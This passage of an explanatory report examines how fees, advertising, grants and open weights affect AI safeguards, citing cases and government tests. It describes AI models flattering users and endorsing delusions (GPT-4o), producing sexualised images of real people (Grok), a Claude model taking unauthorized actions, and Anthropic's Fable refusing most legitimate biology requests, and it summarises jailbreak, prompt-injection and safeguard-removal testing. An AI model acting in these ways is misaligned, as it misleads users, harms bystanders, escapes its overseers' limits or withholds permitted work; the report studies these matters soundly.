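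Tsoy doesn't analyse developers that charge no fee, but extending the theory to them suggests that they lack the provider's reason for safety work, since they have no fee to raise. They would need another reason, such as their reputation, the law, principle or sales of a complementary product. Nvidia, for example, might worry that a scandal over a free model would hurt its chip sales.

His argument also holds only if the paying customer is the one harmed by an accident and recognises it as an accident. This is often true of businesses, but less often of people who use a chatbot at home.

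### What business customers pay for

Businesses that offer chatbots to the public most closely resemble Tsoy's travel agencies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed them about a discount. An airline liable for such mistakes has an obvious reason to pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer of them, or to choose another supplier.

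It is harder to establish whether such customers have made closed models safer. Anthropic has based its strategy on the assumption that they can. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He also acknowledged that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) explained how the competition is supposed to work, using employees as his main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect, but gives no example. Skilled staff may therefore put more pressure on AI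 companies than buyers do, at least in Anthropic's experience.

Business customers also want things that conflict with caution. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that many of Anthropic's customers rely on predictable release schedules to plan their own products. If a developer holds back a model for more testing, those customers have to wait.

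Revenue from business customers probably strengthens safeguards against errors that would embarrass those customers or cost them money. The evidence for this is mostly theory and claims by companies with products to sell.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to win approval. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for virtually any idea, including destructive ones. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days.

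In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to improve the model's default personality. It used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may well click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises a bad business plan, then regret following its advice a month later.

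This case is difficult for Tsoy's theory. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and wants the fault fixed. But in this case some ChatGPT users liked the faulty behaviour, at least at first, so their reactions rewarded what OpenAI should have been training out.

In a longer account in May 2025, OpenAI said that a few expert testers had found the new version slightly off before release, but that it released it anyway because the ordinary tests and users' reactions looked good. The New York Times reported that November that OpenAI chose the update over other candidates partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

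OpenAI's own account establishes that the pursuit of users' approval weakened the safeguard. It is plausible but unproven that OpenAI pursued approval to earn more money. A user who returns every day is more likely to buy a subscription, so the company had a commercial reason to value the measure that misled it. However, its April statement describes a mistake in interpreting feedback, and ChatGPT had no advertising at the time.

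Commercial pressure also gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the update quickly, because public complaints threatened its reputation. It could withdraw the update for all users because the model was closed, but a hosted service with no revenue could have done the same.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), it also concluded that it should test for personality faults as it does for other safety risks. These changes are sensible, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click, and someone dependent on a chatbot may report being very satisfied with it.

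### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising makes people's attention more valuable to a company, because it can show more adverts to someone who stays longer. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States for adults using ChatGPT's free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. More expensive plans would not show adverts.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would label adverts and keep them separate from the answers. It said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or let advertisers see conversations. During the test, it would not show adverts to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

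Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can see whether an advert has a label or appears beside a conversation about depression. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trains its models to keep people talking, because that depends on internal decisions, and the GPT-4o update is a reason to worry about those decisions. A company can keep a promise not to optimise for time spent and still optimise for something closely related, such as thumbs-up clicks or daily visits.

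Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 as the test began, made a related criticism in the New York Times. She expected the first adverts to follow the company's principles, but worried that OpenAI would come to depend on the income and then have a strong incentive to override its own rules. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would carry no adverts, and promoted this in a Super Bowl commercial. The promise cost it relatively little revenue, since most of its income comes from businesses and developers.

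Advertising might also help safety by paying for people to use a hosted service with filters and account monitoring when they might otherwise choose a free service with weaker safeguards. But that benefit depends on OpenAI keeping its safeguards strong, even if they make people use ChatGPT less.

On balance, advertising revenue adds pressure to weaken safeguards against flattery and dependence. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Hitzig's criticism shows that it has weakened those safeguards or changed ChatGPT's answers.

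### Grok's images and the paywall

Flattery at least affects the person using the service, whereas sexualised images of real people give the customer what they asked for and harm someone else.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to edit photographs of women and sometimes children to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. On 9 January it began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images through its account on X, but people could still make such images for free in the separate Grok app. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the change simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

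Within a week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating.

X defended the paywall as an additional protection that would help hold people accountable for breaking the law or X's rules. Requiring payment does make users easier to identify, and a fee deters casual abuse. But a paywall doesn't stop subscribers from making abusive images, and the company earns income from those who want to make them. xAI had already been selling permissiveness since August 2025, when it began offering subscribers a "spicy" mode for sexual content.

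The people in the photographs were not paying xAI, so they could not put pressure on it by withholding payment. In Tsoy's terms, xAI had little to lose from these accidents until governments threatened to block or fine it, and it introduced its strictest rule only after these threats.

Revenue probably weakened the safeguard in this case, and the paywall at best replaced a strong safeguard with a weak one. The order of events is well documented, but xAI's motives are not. Without figures for new subscriptions, outsiders can't tell whether the paywall made money or only reduced the number of images.

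### Anthropic delays its next model

The decisions that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 are the best example of a developer putting safety ahead of sales. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers.

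*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and was not responding to an incident. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported an earlier, partial pause in the summer that did follow an incident.

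The pause on releases is the clearer sacrifice of revenue, because Anthropic can't sell a model widely while holding it back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". But Amodei didn't name the models or say how much revenue the company had lost. Its existing models remain on sale, including two it released on 9 November, so most of its income should continue.

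The training delay does not reduce sales today, but it could reduce them greatly later if a competitor gets ahead. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. This move is harder to dismiss as publicity because those employees could otherwise have been improving its products.

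#### How much the delay changes

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the six-week training delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's simulation, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. According to Rojas, Amodei says that smaller-scale work will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

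The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, but the delay has other purposes. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, that protection will remain after training begins. The delay could therefore be worthwhile for Anthropic's own model even if it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time.

A third measure might slow progress more. Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on making models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days if developers applied the rule to every new model. Only Anthropic has adopted it, as an experiment.

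#### Whether revenue helped or hurt

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Investors may see caution as good for business, as Amodei has long argued, or they may have been reacting to rumours that spread over the same weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

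Anthropic could also afford to delay training. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A smaller company that needed a new model to pay its staff would have found the same decision much harder. The money made caution easier, but much of it came from investors rather than customers.

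Some observers doubt how much Anthropic has given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access similar to that of its employees, so they may be able to check.

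Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. This seems to fit the evidence. In November Anthropic strengthened its safeguards despite revenue pressure. The measures are public, but their cost and the full motives behind them are not.

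Competition still limits how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, more than three times the delay from a 14-day wait. Anthropic may have chosen 14 days partly to learn how such a rule works in practice, but 14 days is also the longest it has so far been willing to wait while its competitors continue.

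## What happens to safety layers when the weights are released?

Once people download a model's weights, the developer no longer controls access to it, and the host's filters, account monitoring and power to suspend users no longer apply. The copy keeps only the safeguards built in through refusal training and data filtering, and further training can weaken these. Anthropic, by contrast, could hold back its new models until it had better misuse classifiers because it controls access to them.

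This matters more as open models improve. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on short cybersecurity tasks just before Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, down from six to ten months a year earlier. The gap was wider on longer tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking skills become available without the same safeguards.

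Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. In September Anthropic also argued that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. UK AISI has no model to sell, so commercial interest is less likely to explain its estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the filters on a closed service keep a dangerous skill under control for some months, until an open model has the same skill.

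### Filtering the training data

Several developers now remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it, but most publish few details. The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. It examined whether filtering out biology related to weapons would still protect a model after someone had tried to train the knowledge back in.

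Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the rest as harmless or not. Because the quick word search had already cleared most documents, the second stage added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

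O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on all the data. For the most strictly filtered version, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, more than 8% of the total. For another, they used the second stage for the last part of training, which kept more ordinary science in the data.

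The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they kept 868 questions that other models could not answer correctly from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model could not compare the possible answers.

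The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but they matched the unfiltered model on subjects such as law, history and common sense. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on them either, although it quickly disabled one of the safeguards used for comparison. A business that adapts a model for its own work could break that kind of safeguard by accident.

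The study tested only small models that had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, although a person who already has that information needs the model's help less. No combination of safeguards withstood every combination of attacks.

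Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour, so a filter that works for virology may do little against harassment. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand abuse to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove.

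OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets. Gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two results are compatible, because a model that sees half of the relevant documents can still learn much of their content.

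Closed developers can also benefit more from filtering than open ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a host could filter a model's training data and then give trusted users, such as virologists, access to a separate database of the removed material. The host could presumably charge for that access. An open developer cannot tell a virologist from anyone else who downloads the model.

### Testing the worst case before release

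Developers of open models have often measured safety by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses. But this only shows how the released version behaves, and an attacker could alter it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made copies that were as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and tested those instead. They assumed an expert attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

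Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than o3 overall in cybersecurity. In separate biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open DeepSeek R1 with web search.

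OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add only slightly to the dangers of existing open models, which contributed to its decision to release the weights. If anything, the comparison overstated the danger gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI did not alter the DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen models as it had altered gpt-oss.

This kind of test is much more useful than a refusal rate, but the standard for passing it can become looser over time. If every developer compares its model only with what is already public, each release can pass while adding a little risk, and the total keeps growing. The result also becomes outdated, because the weights remain available while attackers' data and training methods improve.

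Few open developers could repeat OpenAI's test of its open model to the same standard. OpenAI used its best training methods, its own biology datasets and money from its closed models, on a budget that a university or small start-up could not match.

### Safety training for Muse Spark Open

Meta had credited the refusals of its closed Muse Spark model to filtered training data, safety training and system guardrails. When it released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it could no longer rely on the guardrails. According to the model card that Lambert quotes, Meta gave the model additional safety training to help it resist misuse "as a standalone model". In the card, Meta also recommends that anyone who deploys the model add guardrails suited to their own use.

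Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had strong safeguards in every risk category the company measured and met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, so people could download the model before outside experts had read the complete evidence. The announcement does not mention testing a deliberately worsened copy of the model, as OpenAI did.

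The extra training seems to have reduced the model's performance only slightly. Some observers thought it had "broken" the model, which was weaker than the earlier Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks Meta more likely started from the older Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the model lost only one point on a widely used index of ability.

How much protection remains depends on where the model runs. A hosting company may add filters and account checks, but Meta also promotes running the model at home on two Apple desktop computers, where there is no host. Nobody there is required to follow the advice about guardrails. A usage policy still applies, but Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the licence.

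Meta has kept a stronger safeguard for its best model, Muse Wonder, by not releasing the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed. Meta also has commercial reasons to do so, and outsiders can't tell which reasons mattered more.

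### Official tests of Chinese models

Government testers have compared several Chinese open models with American closed ones. In some tests they compared the models alone, while in others they compared a downloaded model with a complete commercial service.

The most detailed comparison of safeguards is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers without adding filters. It did the same with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The American models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, had the same guardrails as the versions sold to the public.

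CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They also gave it ten practical tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused these, although each task allowed up to 300 messages, which suggests that a safeguard triggered by openly malicious wording does little to stop someone who avoids it.

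GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. It resisted hijacking fairly well. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind and none succeeded. CAISI's specially designed attacks took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open models, but fewer than against the American models.

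CAISI left every model's built-in safeguards in place, so these results understate the danger from someone who alters a downloaded model. The danger to customers of Z.AI's own service may be lower than these results suggest, because that service could have filters that CAISI did not test.

The British and American institutes jointly tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This time they switched off the American models' system guardrails to see what the models could do.

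| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for building attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's software | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so real companies would usually be harder targets. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models were more capable, but the public could use them only with their filters in place. UK AISI and CAISI had removed those filters for the test.

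The set-ups of the main tests are easy to confuse:

| Test | Closed models | Open models | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss | A version of o3 that does not refuse | Gpt-oss made deliberately worse, others unaltered | What each model could do for an attacker |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, ability | System guardrails off | No added guardrails | The models alone |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, safeguards | System guardrails on | No added guardrails | A complete service and a model alone |
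| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | System guardrails off | Kimi K3 before its weights were public | Hacking ability |

None of these tests compares two complete services, such as Claude and Z.AI's paid API, although many customers face that choice. Testing a model through another company's API can also mislead. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 independently, warns that some of its refusal figures partly measure the hosting company's filters. Its results for misaligned behaviour and persuasion also differed several-fold between two set-ups of the same model.

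CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to succeed. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek behind American models in performance, cost and security. When NIST announced it in 2025, the US commerce secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI described its methods for the GLM-5.2 evaluation, which makes the results easier to trust, and some of those results favoured the Chinese model.

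#### Is the difference due to openness?

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American services does not isolate the effect of releasing weights, because the developers also differ in nationality, legal duties and money. CAISI puts Z.AI's 2025 revenue at $105 million, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's. Z.AI published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. It may have had less money for safety work or cared less about it.

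Comparing only open models rules out release as the cause of any difference between them. All three Chinese models ran without added filters, yet GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other two. The released version of gpt-oss, which comes from a much richer developer, scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer. Developers of open models can therefore build in strong refusals, though these may not last.

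Kimi K3 suggests that a hosted service can have weak safeguards too. Mowshowitz saw no explicit safeguards against misuse when the model was available only through Moonshot's own services. The weights had not yet been released, so their release can't explain the missing safeguards. Moonshot's launch post also said almost nothing about risks. The evidence is thin, though, because Mowshowitz relied partly on reports from users on social media.

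### What openness can repair

Some experts argue that open models also have safety advantages, and *Media Monitor* reports that they compare these models to open-source software. Outsiders can look for faults without the developer's permission and fix what they find.

The official tests partly support this. CAISI could study GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but it needed versions of the closed models without their usual guardrails to measure their full abilities, and the public can't get those versions. Anzen Research published all its logs and settings for Kimi K3, so others can check its work. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so other researchers could investigate why the filtering worked.

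A fix to a model with released weights helps only the people who install it. A hospital will probably want the corrected version, but someone who wants help with an attack can keep the faulty one, which the developer cannot recall. Openness is therefore more useful for correcting honest mistakes than for preventing deliberate misuse.

People misuse closed models as well. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's own reports of attackers who used existing models to write phishing messages and malicious code. Such reports can't show whether people misuse open or closed models more, because a company that runs a service can see and count abuse, while nobody sees most of what people do with open models on private computers. A long list of incidents on a closed service may partly reflect good monitoring.

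Strict filters on closed services also hinder honest users. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Fable model refused most of the requests in an OpenAI test of computational biology, on which Kimi K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5. A biologist whose requests Fable refuses may use K3 instead, in which case the filter has protected nobody and Anthropic has lost a customer to a model with fewer safeguards.

### Who pays for the missing layers?

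The deployer of an open model can put back many of the missing safety layers, and some of the tools are free. OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open-weight models that sort content according to a policy they are given. But the deployer still has to write that policy, pay for the extra computing power and deal with users whose requests it blocks.

The developer pays for the built-in safeguards, which can be fairly cheap if the filtering cost in *Deep Ignorance* and Lambert's estimate for Muse Spark Open are typical. However, a developer that charges no fee earns nothing directly from these safeguards and has little reason to spend heavily on refusals it expects others to remove. Mowshowitz remarked that relying on such safeguards in K3 would have been foolish because its weights were about to become public.

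An inference provider is in the best position to replace filters and account monitoring because it sees the requests, but its margins are thin. By the rough figures given earlier, a provider keeps about 10 cents per million tokens after running costs of 13 cents. A filter that added a tenth to those costs would take 1.3 cents, or 13% of that margin. The provider would also lose fees from the requests it blocked.

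Competition makes this harder because a customer who dislikes one host's filters can get the same model from another. Meta listed seven API platforms for Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. A host could sell strict safeguards to banks or hospitals that need them. That would protect those customers, but people looking for an unfiltered model would go elsewhere. NVIDIA leaves some of the safety testing to its customers. In *Muse Glimmer*, its documentation for Meta's smaller open model, it tells them that safe deployment requires additional testing with data from their own use.

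The business that deploys the model often has the clearest financial reason to pay for safety layers, as in Tsoy's theory. It also knows what its chatbot is for, so a travel agency, for example, can block every subject except travel. This is much easier than deciding which questions about viruses are dangerous.

| Who | Safety layers it can provide | What it gains | What it has little reason to pay for |
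|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data filtering, refusal training, tests before release | Reputation, sales of other products | Protecting other companies' customers |
| Inference provider | Filters, account checks, suspension | Customers who want a managed service | Filters so strict that customers leave |
| Deploying business | Limits suited to its own use | Fewer costly mistakes | Preventing misuse elsewhere |

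When someone runs a model privately, only the developer's safety layers remain. A closed service has similar gaps in its incentives, as Grok's images showed, but one company controls all its layers, and a government can pressure that company. With open weights, responsibility is divided, and the harm that nobody has a commercial reason to prevent often falls on people outside the transaction.

Public bodies and donors fill part of the gap. Governments paid for the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on chips donated by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. Any developer can now use the published method, but each still decides whether to filter its next model.

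## How do grants, donations and payment companies shape community projects?

Public money and donations pay for whole models as well as for tests and filters. A developer that relies on grants doesn't have to please customers, but its funders still decide what they will pay for. Community projects, which volunteers run or supply with models, may also depend on a crowdfunding site, a card processor or a company that rents out computers. Any of these companies can set rules for a project without owning it or helping to make its models.

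### Who pays for Olmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the Olmo language models (formerly written OLMo). Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and his company and later his estate funded it. Most of its money today comes from the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation set up on Allen's instructions, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

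Ai2 also leads a five-year, $152 million project to build AI models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in more than $152 million every two days on average.

In return, NSF expects "a fully open suite" of models for American scientists, trained on scientific data and literature. The first uses include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. The funders are paying for openness, which is usually a separate choice from funding, so Ai2 would not be delivering what NSF announced if it kept the models closed.

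The funders have other aims too. NSF wants the United States to produce the leading open models, a goal set out in the White House's AI Action Plan. Nvidia's support is partly ordinary business, because the company gains when more researchers have models to run on its chips. GeekWire reports that the project's first computing cluster, which Ai2 began using in spring 2026, runs on Nvidia chips.

Ai2 publishes much more than its models' weights. When it released *Olmo 3* in November 2025, it opened up every stage of the model's development and let users trace the model back to its training data. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with code, training logs, test results and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved part-way through training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when an ability or fault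 appeared, then change the training from that point and see whether it still appears.

This openness is arguably Ai2's main contribution to safety. Ai2 says independent researchers who studied its releases found unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. Ai2 also does more conventional safety work, such as training its chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 it released WildGuard, a free model that anyone running a chatbot can use to flag harmful requests and answers.

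### Ai2 loses its leaders

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. He wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donated money.

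Microsoft soon hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had jointly led Olmo.

Ai2's main funder may have contributed to the departures. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general yearly grant with money for individual proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

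If the unnamed sources are right, the fund could change what Ai2 works on without forbidding anything. The fund would be more likely to approve a proposal for a cancer research tool than one for the next Olmo. Ai2 could still publish every detail of its models, but it would have less money to make them.

So far Ai2 has kept releasing open work. Hilf said Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes and that the departures didn't affect the NSF project. In a May interview published by Ai2 (2026), interim chief executive Peter Clark called open models "fundamental". In October Ai2 released new software for training large models. Olmicro's models are small by design, so they can't be used to judge whether Ai2 can still build large models itself.

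Lambert, who led the later stages of Olmo's training, is less optimistic about fully open models in general. He left Ai2 later in 2026 and wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he had been unable to start another big project after Olmo 3. He added that fully open methods for the later stages of training were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind.

### Switzerland's public model

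Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). CSCS provided more than 10 million hours of chip time for Apertus and some specialised models. The board that oversees the two universities also funded the work, and the telecoms company Swisscom (2025) contributed as a partner. If renting a comparable chip cost $2 an hour, the chip time would be worth more than $20 million.

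The developers want Switzerland to have an alternative to commercial models that it can inspect and control. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This aim affected the training data. The developers used only public material, removed personal data and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the pages had been copied before the request. They also included text in more than 1,000 languages, among them Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies.

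Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, can also understand images and audio. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, and the developers publish its training data and code. According to CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and the Basel news site Bajour runs it in its newsroom.

Public funding has not made Apertus a strong competitor. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the model's first year, but also early complaints that it was "unusable" and continuing weaknesses on important tasks. A canton that needs private translation may accept a weaker model, but someone choosing a general chatbot probably won't.

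The universities are also not responsible for every service built on Apertus. In Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, EPFL says it neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data. Current AI, a group that promotes AI in the public interest, built the chatbot with partners in seven weeks. Taxpayers' money for the model therefore doesn't necessarily pay for the filters on such a service.

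### Stable Diffusion 2 and its missing people

Volunteers who adapt an existing model depend on what its developer put into it. Stability AI, a British start-up, released the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users quickly began building on them. Some made sexual images, including images of real people.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 on 24 November 2022 after removing sexual material from the training data. A classifier scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the company dropped everything above 0.1. Chief executive Emad Mostaque told users that an open model could not safely learn about both children and sexual images, because people could combine the two. Stability had raised $101 million from investors the month before.

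Many users were angry. The new model could barely produce nudes, but it was also worse at ordinary pictures of people, because such a low limit had removed many harmless photographs. Users also complained that it no longer imitated particular artists well, which happened because Stability had replaced the part of the model that interprets written requests.

Stability released version 2.1 on 7 December, 13 days later. It had continued the training with a filter limit of 0.98, which let many more pictures through, and it acknowledged that the first filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the data.

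Users had influence even though they had paid nothing for the weights. They made the tools and adapted versions that attracted other people to Stable Diffusion, and many of them stayed with version 1.5. Stability had just raised money because its model was popular, so it had good reason to win them back. It also had a technical reason to correct the filter, which removed so many harmless pictures.

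Stable Diffusion 1.5 has lasted longer than version 2. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the change log of the model-sharing site Civitai, describes a training tool added in November 2026 that supports 1.5 and its successor SDXL but does not list version 2.

Stability itself has become stricter, and its usage policy has banned sexually explicit output since 31 July 2025. The day before, Civitai stopped offering Stability's main models in its online image generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

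### Kickstarter suspends Unstable Diffusion

Unstable Diffusion, an online community that used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images, decided to train a less restricted model. In December 2022 it asked for $25,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and received pledges of more than $56,000. Artists objected to the campaign, partly because developers train image models on artists' work without permission.

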